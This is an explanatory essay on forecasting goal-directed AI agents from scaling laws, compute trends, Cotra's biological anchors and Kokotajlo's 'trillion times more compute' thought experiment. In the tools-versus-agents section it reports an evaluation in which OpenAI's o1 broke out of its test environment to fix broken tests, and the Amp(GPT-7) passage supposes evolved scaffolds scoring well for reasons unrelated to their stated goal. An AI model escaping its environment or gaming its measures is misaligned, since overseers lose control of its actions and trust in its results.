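# Forecasting goal-directed AI systems from early demonstrations and compute scaling trends

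## What these forecasts predict and how they are built

A goal-directed AI system, or agent, chooses a series of actions to bring about an outcome and adjusts them when circumstances change. Software that books a trip and switches to a train when the flight is sold out is an agent, unlike software that writes a paragraph about trains on request. In 2020 the company OpenAI published GPT-3, a program that could write passable text on a very wide range of subjects. Since then, forecasters have tried to work out when capable agents would arrive and what they would be like. Their main evidence has been demonstrations by early systems and the growth of the computing power that developers use for training.

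Agents get this attention partly because they are useful and partly because they are risky. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, points out that a user often cannot specify every step of a task in advance. An agent can find the plans and sub-goals itself. The paper also treats this ability as a distinctive source of risk. A user who gives an agent only an end goal has not chosen the steps in between.

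### Language models, reinforcement learning and scaffolds

A language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It writes longer passages by adding each predicted token to the text and predicting again. The predictions come from a neural network, a web of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are the model's parameters, and large models have billions of them.

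In pretraining, developers run enormous amounts of text through the network and adjust its parameters slightly after each wrong prediction. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model is good at continuing text, but pretraining does not reward it for completing tasks.

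Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by scoring the results of its actions and making the actions that earned reward more likely. The score can come from human raters, an automatic check on code, or winning a game. In a game the reward may arrive only after hundreds of moves, so training reinforces whole sequences of moves that end well. This makes RL the obvious route to goal-directed behaviour, and developers now routinely apply it to pretrained models.

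A scaffold is software around a language model that gives it tools, memory and a loop for acting. The scaffold gives the model a goal and a list of tools, and the model writes its next action. The scaffold carries out that action, adds the result to the model's next input, and repeats the process. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, called such arrangements "bureaucracies". His example in *What 2026 looks like* was an assistant that is told to buy a USB stick and passes the task to a "smart buyer" component, which searches the web, compares prices and reviews, and makes the purchase. He likened a single pass through the network to a snap judgment. A loop lets the model leave notes for its next pass, so many snap judgments might add up to something more like deliberation.

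### Generality, goal-directedness and competence

In 2021, Kokotajlo also distinguished between generality and goal-directedness. He considered GPT-3 general but not goal-directed, and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, goal-directed but narrow.

Generality is the range of tasks a system can take on. Before GPT-3, developers usually adapted a language model to each new task with thousands of labelled examples or more. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They described each task to the model in words, often with a few worked examples, and didn't change its parameters. AlphaGo chose moves because they led towards a win and adjusted to its opponent's replies, but it could only play Go. Its successor AlphaZero could master several games, but it had to repeat the reinforcement learning process from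 scratch for each one (DeepMind, 2021).

Generality and goal-directedness are both different from competence. A system could have both and still be bad at nearly everything. Kokotajlo called GPT-3 general while insisting that it was nowhere near human level, and AlphaGo outplayed the best humans, but only at Go.

Competence is hard to separate from goal-directedness because, from the outside, people see only behaviour. *Agency from a causal perspective* defines agency as acting *as if* trying to steer the world in some direction, which avoids the question of whether the system really wants anything. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a natural test, which is to pick a candidate goal and compare the agent's actions with the best possible way of reaching it. But an agent can fall short of the best either because it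 lacks the ability or because it has the ability and doesn't use it.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and measure it like this:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score)

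One of their tasks is to build the tallest possible two-block tower after measuring the blocks with an unreliable ruler. Suppose, with invented numbers, that stacking blocks at random gives 15 cm on average, an agent's measuring skill would allow 17 cm, and the agent gets 16 cm. Its goal-directedness is 1/2, because it achieves 1 cm of the possible 2 cm improvement over random stacking. A clumsier agent whose skill would allow only 16 cm gets the full score of 1 for building a tower of the same height.

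The measure requires an estimate of what the agent could do. Everitt and colleagues make this estimate by testing the agent separately on the parts of the task, but much real work does not divide neatly into parts. The measure also concerns only goals that the user supplies, so it cannot show whether a system has goals that nobody gave it, and some of the more alarming forecasts depend on systems having such goals.

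### Counting compute

Forecasters measure training compute in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, and a run's training compute is the total number it uses. FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. Because the totals are so large, forecasters use orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, two OOMs a factor of 100, and half an OOM a factor of about 3.2. When two quantities multiply, their OOMs add, so forecasters can add up the OOMs of growth from several causes.

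For a language model there is a handy rule:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) shows where the 6 comes from. As a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. A backward pass then works out how each parameter should change, at about twice the cost of the forward pass. That adds 4. GPT-3 had 174.6 billion active parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so:

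6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP

A machine performing a million billion operations every second would need about ten years for this.

The rule leaves out some of the computation for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others in the text. This hardly matters for GPT-3, which has 96 layers, a width of 12,288 and a window of 2,048 tokens. The omitted computation is about 1.4% of its forward pass, according to the formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. But the omitted share grows with the length of the window, and in a GPT-3-shaped network reading 200,000 tokens at once, the omitted computation would exceed all the computation the rule counts.

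Researchers still use the rule. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies it to several open models, including Qwen3-8B. This model has less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters, but it trained on 36 trillion tokens, and its total of 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP is more than five times GPT-3's. A model's size alone is therefore a poor guide to its compute. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, the rule counts only the active ones. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token, so using the larger number would overstate its compute about thirtyfold.

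RL requires a different compute calculation because the model must generate attempts before it can learn from them. For each generated token, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 2 operations per parameter for the forward pass that generates the attempt, 2 for running it through a reference model, and 6 for the usual training, or roughly 10 in total. Estimates that cover only pretraining omit all of this compute, which matters more as developers devote more compute to RL.

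### From compute to a date

The forecasts share a chain of four assumptions, though few state all of them. They assume that developers will have a certain amount of compute by some year, that this compute will produce a certain level of capability, that something will turn the capability into goal-directed action, and that the early demonstration that prompted the forecast was the start of a trend. A forecast can be wrong if even one of these assumptions fails.

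The amount of compute is the easiest part to quantify. It depends on how much money developers will spend and how much computing a dollar buys. Better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations, and forecasters often account for this with effective compute, the amount that the old methods would have needed to match the new result. In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo supposed that between 2020 and 2025 better methods would cut the compute needed to pretrain a giant model by a factor of ten, and that compute itself would become ten times cheaper. A model that would have cost a billion dollars to pretrain in 2020 would therefore cost ten million in 2025.

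The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives more recent measurements. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, or 0.7 OOMs, and the biggest runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP by 2025. Algorithmic efficiency has improved by a factor of between two and six a year, and that uncertainty compounds over a multi-year forecast. Small differences in the dates chosen also matter. The report mentions 125-fold growth by 2030 in one place and roughly 3,000-fold in another, which correspond to three and about five years of fivefold annual growth. The trend also depends on continued funding. The compute for a leading training run cost around $500 million at the time, and the next generation was projected to cost $1 billion to $10 billion.

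The effect of more compute on what AI systems can do is much less certain. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that relate a model's error in predicting text to its size, data or training compute. Forecasters have to infer from that error whether an agent can fix a bug or run a project, and individual abilities do not always improve as smoothly as the error does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of adding large numbers, where performance jumped once people prompted models to work step by step. Forecasters could not have predicted this improvement from a graph of training compute, because it came from a change in how people used the models.

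Forecasters then have to predict how capability turns into action. They disagree most about this step, which has no natural unit of measurement. Kokotajlo expected developers to combine the broad knowledge of pretrained models with the goal-seeking of game-playing systems, by building a language model into a larger system and training the whole with RL. Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, used the word "unhobbling" in the essay *Situational Awareness* for the gains that turn a chatbot into an agent. Others doubt that a chatbot with tools, run in a loop, is an agent in any interesting sense. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can decide how far an agent with a given set of capabilities acts without its user, whose role can range from an operator directing it to an observer watching it work. If so, the arrival of autonomous agents depends partly on what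 companies choose to build and what customers will accept.

A single impressive demonstration is weak evidence of a trend, because developers publish their successes and a method that works once may stop improving when it is scaled up. Results from the same method at several sizes are better evidence if they follow a consistent trend. For example, Brown and colleagues trained eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, so readers could see how performance changed with size. Even a consistent trend, however, does not show at what size it will change.

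From all this, a forecaster produces timelines, meaning a probability distribution over when a given level of AI will arrive. "Short" timelines put much of the probability on the near future. People often quote a distribution as if it were a single date. Aschenbrenner claims that "AGI by 2027 is strikingly plausible," where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. This claim is compatible with either a 20% or an 80% chance.

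When compute grows exponentially, a large error in the estimated compute requirement may shift a forecast by only a few years, but the shift depends heavily on the growth rate. Aschenbrenner estimated that compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow by about half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year, which together add one OOM of effective compute. At that rate, a forecaster who underestimates the compute needed for an ability by a factor of a thousand is wrong by only three years. If growth in effective compute slows to a quarter of an OOM a year, the same mistake makes the forecast wrong by twelve years. If what is missing is something other than compute, this calculation can't predict when the ability will arrive.

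The forecasts rest on different assumptions. In one thought experiment, Kokotajlo assumes a trillion times more compute and considers what people could build with it. He also compares DeepMind's XLand agents, which learned to play many games in a simulated world, with GPT-1, the first model in OpenAI's GPT series. That comparison depends almost entirely on whether one demonstration starts a trend. Aschenbrenner's forecast assumes that compute and algorithms will improve steadily, and that "unhobbling", which means changes such as added tools that let models use more of their abilities, will then turn the models into agents. The evaluation group METR instead measures how long a task agents can complete, so forecasters who use its measurements don't have to guess what a given amount of compute will make possible. They still have to assume that the trend will continue and that the test tasks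 resemble the work people care about.

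## GPT-1 to GPT-3 and the scaling hypothesis

Comparing XLand with GPT-1 makes sense only because of what followed GPT-1. From 2018 to 2020, OpenAI released three language models of nearly the same design, each much larger than the last and needing less preparation for a new task. Many later forecasts treat this sequence as a pattern in which a weak first demonstration, followed by much more compute, leads to abilities few people expected.

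| Model | Year | Parameters | Training compute | How people gave it a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | about 100 million | probably below 2 × 10^20 FLOP | further training on labelled examples |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.5 billion | roughly 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP | a written prompt, with poor results |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP | a written prompt, often with 10 to 100 worked examples |

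The GPT-2 figure is imprecise because Brown and colleagues say only that training took "tens of petaflop/s-days", and one petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. They give no figure for GPT-1. The usual rule, 6 × parameters × tokens, would give 6 × 100 million × 300 billion = 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP if GPT-1 had trained on as many tokens as GPT-3. It trained on fewer, so the estimate for GPT-1 is lower than that.

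With GPT-1 and similar models, developers could fine-tune one pretrained network for each language task, adjusting its parameters on labelled examples, instead of designing a separate network each time. GPT-2 could attempt tasks from a prompt alone, but it correctly answered only 4% of the factual questions in Natural Questions. It scored 55 out of 100 on CoQA, which tests reading comprehension through a conversation about a passage. GPT-3 scored 14.6% on Natural Questions and 81.5 on CoQA from instructions alone (zero-shot), and 29.9% and 85.0 when the prompt included worked examples (few-shot). *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes this ability to pick up tasks from a few examples as "mostly absent" in GPT-2.

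GPT-3's few-shot scores were very uneven:

| Test | GPT-3, few-shot | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 86.4% | 68.0%, previous best |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 71.2% | 68.0%, best fine-tuned system, which could look up documents |
| SAT analogies | 65.2% | 57%, average college applicant |
| SuperGLUE (eight language tasks) | 71.8 | 89.0, best fine-tuned system |
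| WiC (is a word used in the same sense twice?) | 49.4% | 50%, guessing |

Brown and colleagues were unsure how much GPT-3 learned new tasks from the examples in its prompt and how much it only recognised tasks from its training text. Unscrambling words looks more like learning, since such artificial puzzles are rare on the web and GPT-3 could hardly do them without examples. GPT-3's ability to translate must come mostly from pretraining.

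### The scaling law of 2020

A few months before GPT-3, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* gave a formula for how a model's loss falls as compute grows. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. It is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. A model that always assigned the correct token a probability of 13.5% would have a loss of 2 nats.

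With C as training compute in petaflop/s-days, the law is:

loss = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

The exponent is only 0.050, so ten times more compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or about 0.89, an 11% reduction. A loss of 2 nats falls to 1.78, which raises the typical probability of the correct token from 13.5% to about 17%. Halving the loss takes a million times more compute. The trillionfold increase in Kokotajlo's 2021 thought experiment would reduce the loss to a quarter of its original value, if the law held that far.

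The law assumes that developers choose a suitable model size for their compute and have enough text to train on. Kaplan, McCandlish and their co-authors fitted it to models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3 extended the trend by two more orders of magnitude of compute, and Brown and colleagues saw only a slight departure from the curve, if any. This was better evidence for a forecaster than the three GPT models on their own, because the prediction was made before the larger model matched it.

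Kaplan and his co-authors also advised developers to use most of any extra compute to train larger models. They found that large models learned more from each token, so the best use of a fixed amount of compute was to train a very large model and stop early. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this advice seems inconsistent with their own figures, in which doubling the training text cuts the loss by about 6% and doubling the parameters cuts it by only 5%. But those percentages apply when nothing else is in short supply, not when compute is fixed.

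### The 2022 correction

That advice was wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that parameters and training tokens should grow at the same rate. With ten times the compute, the 2020 law implied a model about 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as much text, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing each by a factor of about 3.2.

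"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" attributes the error in the 2020 scaling laws partly to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run, and a model reaches its best loss only if this decline finishes when training does. The 2020 experiments used the same schedule for every run and treated losses from partway through as the results of shorter runs. Those losses were too high, which made training on less text look less effective than it was. Most of the 2020 models were also very small, many with fewer than 100 million parameters, and the trend bends slightly at larger sizes.

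To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with roughly the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, but trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests and scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, more than seven points above Gopher.

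They also fitted a new formula, in which N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the irreducible loss. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect predictor would sometimes give the next word a low probability. The second term is the loss added by limited model size, and the third is the loss added by limited training data. For GPT-3 these terms are about 0.06 and 0.25, so by this formula limited data added about four times as much loss as limited size. The predicted loss is 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla.

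The irreducible floor limits how much each tenfold increase in compute can lower the total loss. If developers divide the extra compute well between parameters and text, the increase removes about 30% of the reducible loss. For a model like Chinchilla, that lowers the total from 1.94 to about 1.86, a 4% reduction, while the 2020 law would suggest 11%. Small reductions near the floor may still matter a great deal, but the trend can't continue to zero.

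The new formula was less certain than its precise numbers made it seem. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best allocation in three ways, and the results agreed reasonably well at the model sizes they had trained but diverged at larger ones. For a model with a trillion parameters, one method estimated an optimum of 26.5 trillion training tokens and another 94.1 trillion. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) later reconstructed part of their data and disputed the confidence intervals around the fit. The general advice to use more text has held up better than the exact numbers.

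### From loss to abilities

A forecaster who knew a model's future loss exactly would still not know what the model could do. The loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are easy to predict, and an important ability may affect very few of them. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous writer Gwern gives the example of a model that writes "Janelle ate some ice cream, because he likes sweet things." The pronoun is obviously wrong, but always choosing the right one would lower the model's average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character.

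Arithmetic shows the same gap in GPT-3. The version with 13 billion parameters solved fewer than 10% of three-digit additions, and the full model solved 80%. The full model used about 14 times more compute, which by the 2020 law lowers the loss by only 12%. Brown and colleagues found just 17 of their 2,000 addition problems in the training text, so memorisation doesn't explain the jump. The scoring may explain part of it, because an answer counted only if every digit was right. A model that gets each of three digits right 46% of the time gets the whole answer right about 10% of the time, and one that gets each digit right 93% of the time gets 80% of answers right. Even measured per digit, the improvement is large, and the loss curve gave no indication of it.

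Gwern tried to fill this gap with an argument about what prediction requires. A model first learns simple patterns, such as which letters are common, then words, then which words go together. The remaining errors are ones a person would avoid by understanding the text, such as having a dead character speak. Memorising could remove some of these errors, but a network can't store every sum on the internet, and past some point learning to add is the simpler solution. Gwern concluded that the last small reductions in loss would bring the abilities people most associate with intelligence.

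Gwern's strong scaling hypothesis is that once developers have an architecture that scales, they can train ever larger networks on varied data, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to predict that data. In a weaker version, which Gwern attributes to DeepMind, each component of an intelligent system benefits from scale, but researchers still have to invent the components one by one.

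Gwern acknowledges that the argument could fail if there is not enough text, or if models go on absorbing facts without learning to reason. Gwern also admits not knowing, or knowing anyone who knows, which abilities a further fall in loss would bring. Part of the essay's case for large gains rests on a mistake in units. Gwern wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second in nats. GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 nats, so the loss fell by only about a quarter. The essay's curve had no floor, and its projection for a model with a thousand times GPT-3's compute was 1.24 nats. That is well below the floor that Hoffmann and colleagues later estimated, though the two figures come from different text and are not strictly comparable.

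Opinion of GPT-3 was divided at the time. According to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern's look back two years later, most people found the GPT-3 paper disappointing. Participants in the discussions behind *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) found it remarkable that new abilities had come from size and data alone, and several expected the trend to continue. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *larger language models may disappoint you*, predicted that bigger models would be useful but not "smart" in any way that GPT-3 wasn't, and that little would come of their abstract reasoning.

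The prediction about reasoning failed, but model size was not the only reason. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the best models pretrained with 10^24 FLOP can solve 54% of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions. GPT-3, which used about a third as much compute, got a fifth of three-digit additions wrong. Much of the difference must come from better data and methods, including training after pretraining.

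Their study is also the most direct test of whether pretraining compute predicts benchmark results. They collected scores for about 7,000 models on six benchmarks. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that 98% of models stay below, to measure what good post-training can achieve. They fitted this boundary to models from one period and checked it against models from the following three months.

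A perfect boundary would have 98% of the new models below it at every level of compute. The actual share was off by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a boundary that ignored compute. These errors are in the share of models below the boundary, not in the predicted scores of individual models. On four benchmarks covering knowledge and several kinds of reasoning, the boundary stayed accurate to within two percentage points from one period to the next. In mathematics the boundary kept rising, so a forecaster relying on compute alone would have predicted too little progress.

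This supports a modest version of the forecasters' assumption that compute predicts capability. The test covered only forecasts a few months ahead, at amounts of compute that earlier models had already used. Forecasting from GPT-3 to a model with a thousand times more compute is much harder, and none of the six benchmarks measures how well a system carries out a long task.

### Tools, agents and simulators

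Even a perfect forecast of a model's abilities would not show whether it pursues goals. Brown and colleagues raised this issue in 2020, suggesting that a useful assistant would have to take "goal-directed actions" rather than only predict text. They expected pure prediction to reach its limits eventually and suggested fine-tuning with reinforcement learning as one way forward.

Gwern had argued in an earlier essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that developers would turn predictors into agents. The essay is a reply to Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had proposed building advanced AI as a tool. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which works out the best route and shows it to the driver. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive the car. He argued that if the calculation and the action are separate steps, developers can leave out the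 action and let people decide.

Gwern's first objection is economic. If human approval takes half the time in a process, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed of the process. As the AI improves, the person accounts for a larger share of the delay and may start adding mistakes. In "advanced chess", where people played with computer help, human players went from choosing most moves to losing games through errors as trivial as a misclick. Competition therefore pushes users towards systems that act by themselves. The "want" in the title is a metaphor for this pressure.

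The second objection is that acting makes a system more capable. An agent can choose which data to learn from, run experiments and spend longer on hard problems. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, and became superhuman only by playing against itself. Gwern adds that an agent can always match a tool, because it can choose to only answer questions. This holds only if the agent has learned when acting helps, and Gwern acknowledges that learning this requires enough data.

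GPT-3 was evidence for the second objection, because it was the most general system of its time and had learned from a fixed collection of text without taking any actions. Gwern's answer was that the text records people pursuing goals, so a model that learns to imitate people also learns to act like an agent when prompted to. An appendix to *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives the example of SayCan, a robot system that uses a language model to plan its steps. When asked for a can of Coke, the robot can often find one and bring it back. Gwern argues that if this system isn't an agent, people need another word for it, because the dangers are the same.

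The pseudonymous writer janus set out the opposing view in *Simulators* (2022), that a pretrained model is a simulator that can produce many characters, and any goals belong to the characters. The same parameters can continue a villain's speech and then the hero's reply. In a remark that Gwern quotes, janus compares calling GPT an agent that only cares about playing roles to calling physics an agent that only cares about following its own laws. The way pretraining works supports this view. The training text is already written, so the model's predictions can't change what comes next, and training never rewards a prediction for its consequences.

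The two writers disagree mainly about what to call the behaviour. SayCan chooses a series of actions to bring about an outcome, so it acts as an agent while it fetches the can. The simulator view implies that this goal came from the prompt and will disappear with it. This matters for risk because a system whose goals end with each prompt has no obvious reason to work towards anything between tasks. It could still do harm if someone prompted it to play a harmful character, which is consistent with janus's account.

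Later agent training weakened the simulator argument. When developers use RL to train a model on whether its code runs or its task succeeds, they reward its outputs for their effects. An account of pure prediction still describes pretraining, which remains an important part of training, but no longer covers the whole process. Zhang and colleagues found that pretrained models already came close to the best results of later training on tests of knowledge, but fell far short in mathematics and following instructions.

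Gwern's economic prediction has done well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, observes that AI companies are trying to build agents because their users want them. It also argues that training a system to be more effective tends to make it more "driven". Its evidence includes an evaluation in which OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. This is a striking example of a system finding its own way to complete a task, but people had set the task, so it doesn't show that o1 had a goal of its own or would have kept one afterwards. Only tests of how consistently models pursue goals across different situations could show that.

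## A trillion times more compute: Kokotajlo's 2021 thought experiment

Forecasters had a curve from the GPT models linking compute to prediction error, but it didn't show how much compute was needed to build an AI that transforms the economy. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated that amount by comparing AI training with the human brain and with evolution. Her median estimate was about 10^35 FLOP, roughly a trillion times what GPT-3 used. Kokotajlo thought this was too high. In March 2021 he published *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, in which he asked readers to imagine what people could build with the ideas of 2020 and a trillion times more compute.

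### Cotra's biological anchors

Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. In the 2021 AXRP podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra measured this change by economic growth. TAI would make the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25.

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, and in what year a developer could afford that much. Nobody had trained such a model, so she based the compute estimate on six biological comparisons, or anchors, and gave each a probability. The medians below come from Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a 2022 summary of her work.

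| Anchor | Median training FLOP | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: the brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome: as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution: all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
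| More than any of these | | 10% |

(Epoch AI's summary has the weights for the short and long horizons the other way round.)

The evolution anchor shows how rough these estimates are. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time, each with a worm's nervous system performing 10^4 FLOP per second, over roughly 10^16 seconds, which gives a total of 10^41 FLOP. She also ruled out anything below the 10^23 FLOP that DeepMind used for AlphaStar, its StarCraft-playing program, and treated amounts up to 10^27 as less likely. She reasoned that if so little compute were enough, some company would probably have built a transformative model already.

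The three network anchors carry most of the weight, and for these Cotra used a formula:

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × effective horizon × number of examples

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person processes in one second. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would perform 10^16 FLOP in that time, ten times her estimate for the brain. The effective horizon is the number of subjective seconds of experience needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. A reader's comment on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, her later revision, puts her median number of examples at 22 trillion. For a one-year horizon, about 3 × 10^7 seconds, the formula gives 10^16 × 3 × 10^7 × 2.2 × 10^13 ≈ 7 × 10^36 FLOP, close to the long-horizon median in the table.

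Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty, and it is also the part of her model most relevant to agents. A network learning to write grammatical English can get useful feedback after every word, but one learning to master new skills over several months may get it only at the end of each attempt. If the horizon is a thousand times longer, training takes a thousand times more compute. She thought short-horizon training would be enough for customer service, routine coding and much of a personal assistant's work, but doubted it would be enough for TAI, which might have to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do.

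For the second question, Cotra expected the price of compute to halve about every 2.5 years and better algorithms to halve the compute needed every two to three years. She expected spending on the largest training run to double every two years after 2025 until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Together, these trends multiply effective compute by 1.32 × 1.32 × 1.41 ≈ 2.5 a year, or 0.39 OOMs. At that pace, 12 OOMs take 31 years, from 2020 to about 2051. This simplified calculation leaves out the faster rise in spending that Cotra expected before 2025 and the eventual limits she put on each trend, but the result is close to her actual estimate of a 50% chance by 2052. She gave 10% by 2031 and 78% by 2100. When she released *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that her estimates were "very much in flux".

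### Five projects for the Compute Fairy

In Kokotajlo's story, a Compute Fairy visits Earth in 2016 and makes computers a trillion times faster, with memory and bandwidth to match. Developers who in reality spent 10^23 FLOP on AlphaStar or GPT-3 spend 10^35 in the story. Kokotajlo asks what they would build, and then how likely TAI would be to appear by the end of 2020. The answer to the second question is also an estimate of how much of Cotra's probability should lie at or below 10^35 FLOP.

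His first project, OmegaStar, is a version of AlphaStar ten million times larger. AlphaStar had about 10^8 parameters, a tenth of the number of synapses in a honeybee, while OmegaStar is about the size of a human brain. If the larger network needs no more practice than AlphaStar did, reaching the same level at StarCraft takes 10^23 × 10^7 = 10^30 FLOP. Developers then train it on all 30,000 games in the online store Steam, with as much practice at each as AlphaStar had at StarCraft, switching between games often so that learning one doesn't erase another. Kokotajlo estimates that this takes 10^34 FLOP, a tenth of the available compute, though 30,000 × 10^30 is 3 × 10^34, nearer a third. With the remaining compute, OmegaStar learns to predict the internet's text, images and video, and chats with billions of people, earning reward for keeping them engaged.

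AlphaStar already chose moves because they led to wins, but Kokotajlo thought it behaved more like a system following rules of thumb than a long-term planner, since opponents could sometimes trick it into repeating the same stupid mistake. He hoped that a brain-sized network with 30,000 games to learn would pick up skills that worked in many of them, instead of a separate policy for each. Some people he consulted worried that larger networks of AlphaStar's type might do worse, because the training signal can fade on its way back through the network.

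Amp(GPT-7) is an agent built from a language model, GPT-7, which has 10^17 parameters and trains on 10^17 data points drawn from the world's text, audio and video. The public then writes a huge library of prompts that work like functions in a computer program. One function splits a vague question into concrete ones, another writes a plan for reaching a goal, and another picks the most plausible option from a list. Others search the web, click on links and fine-tune a new copy of GPT-7. Developers fine-tune the model on this library until it can use the functions and write its own.

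The "Amp" stands for amplification, here meaning combining many calls to the model into a system more capable than a single call. A function for writing articles might call a fact-checking function, which pulls out the claims in each paragraph, searches for evidence on each and compares the results. Kokotajlo imagined building such functions into ever larger scaffolds. The most ambitious would run continuously, taking in new data, writing notes for itself to read later, and making and carrying out plans. A text file describing its goal could accompany the notes as a mission statement.

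In this design people can read the agent's goal, because it is in a file. Kokotajlo then adds an evolutionary search. Developers generate 50,000 scaffolds, let each make 100 million calls to GPT-7 (about three years, at one call a second), copy and vary the best performers, and repeat this for 50,000 generations. The surviving scaffolds score well on whatever the developers measure, but they may do so for reasons that have little to do with the mission statement.

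The arithmetic is tighter than Kokotajlo made it look. Training GPT-7 takes 6 × 10^17 × 10^17 = 6 × 10^34 FLOP, which he rounds down to 10^34. For the search he calculated:

50,000 scaffolds × 10^8 calls × 50,000 generations = 2.5 × 10^17 calls

2.5 × 10^17 calls × 10^17 parameters × 6 = 1.5 × 10^35 FLOP

A reader pointed out that the figure of 6 operations per parameter applies only to training. Running a finished model takes 2, so the search requires 5 × 10^34 FLOP. Kokotajlo accepted the correction. Training and search together come to 1.1 × 10^35 FLOP, just over the budget. The reader also noted that the calculation treats each call as a single token. If a call uses 1,000 tokens, the developers can run 50 generations instead of 50,000.

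The other three projects depend less on scaling up the neural networks of 2020:

- Crystal Nights, named after a short story, evolves intelligent creatures in a simulated world. By Cotra's estimate this would take 10^41 FLOP, a million times the budget, so developers would need shortcuts such as starting with large-brained land animals and rewarding creatures with food for solving puzzles.
- Skunkworks spends a million times more compute on each engineering simulation, and another factor of a million on testing 1,000 variants of each design over 1,000 generations. NASA had already evolved antennas in a similar way. A pair of them reached 93% efficiency, against 38% for a conventionally designed pair.
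- Neuromorph scans a human brain, simulates something that resembles it and fills in the unknown details at random. Developers then search through 10 billion variations, running each for a simulated year.

Cotra's estimate of evolution's computation covers the animals' nervous systems but not their environment. In the discussion of *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's*, one participant suggested that simulating a convincing environment would take about one graphics card per human-sized creature, or some 10 billion cards. At 5 × 10^14 FLOP per second each, the cards would add about half as much computation as Cotra had counted for the nervous systems, which would hardly change an estimate this rough.

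### Would the loss fall to a quarter?

To suggest how capable GPT-7 would be, Kokotajlo wrote that its loss would be about 25% of GPT-3's. He put GPT-3's loss at about 50% of GPT-1's, so he told readers to picture an improvement twice as big as the one from GPT-1 to GPT-3. The 2020 scaling law gives this 25% for 12 OOMs of compute, since 10^(−0.05 × 12) ≈ 0.25.

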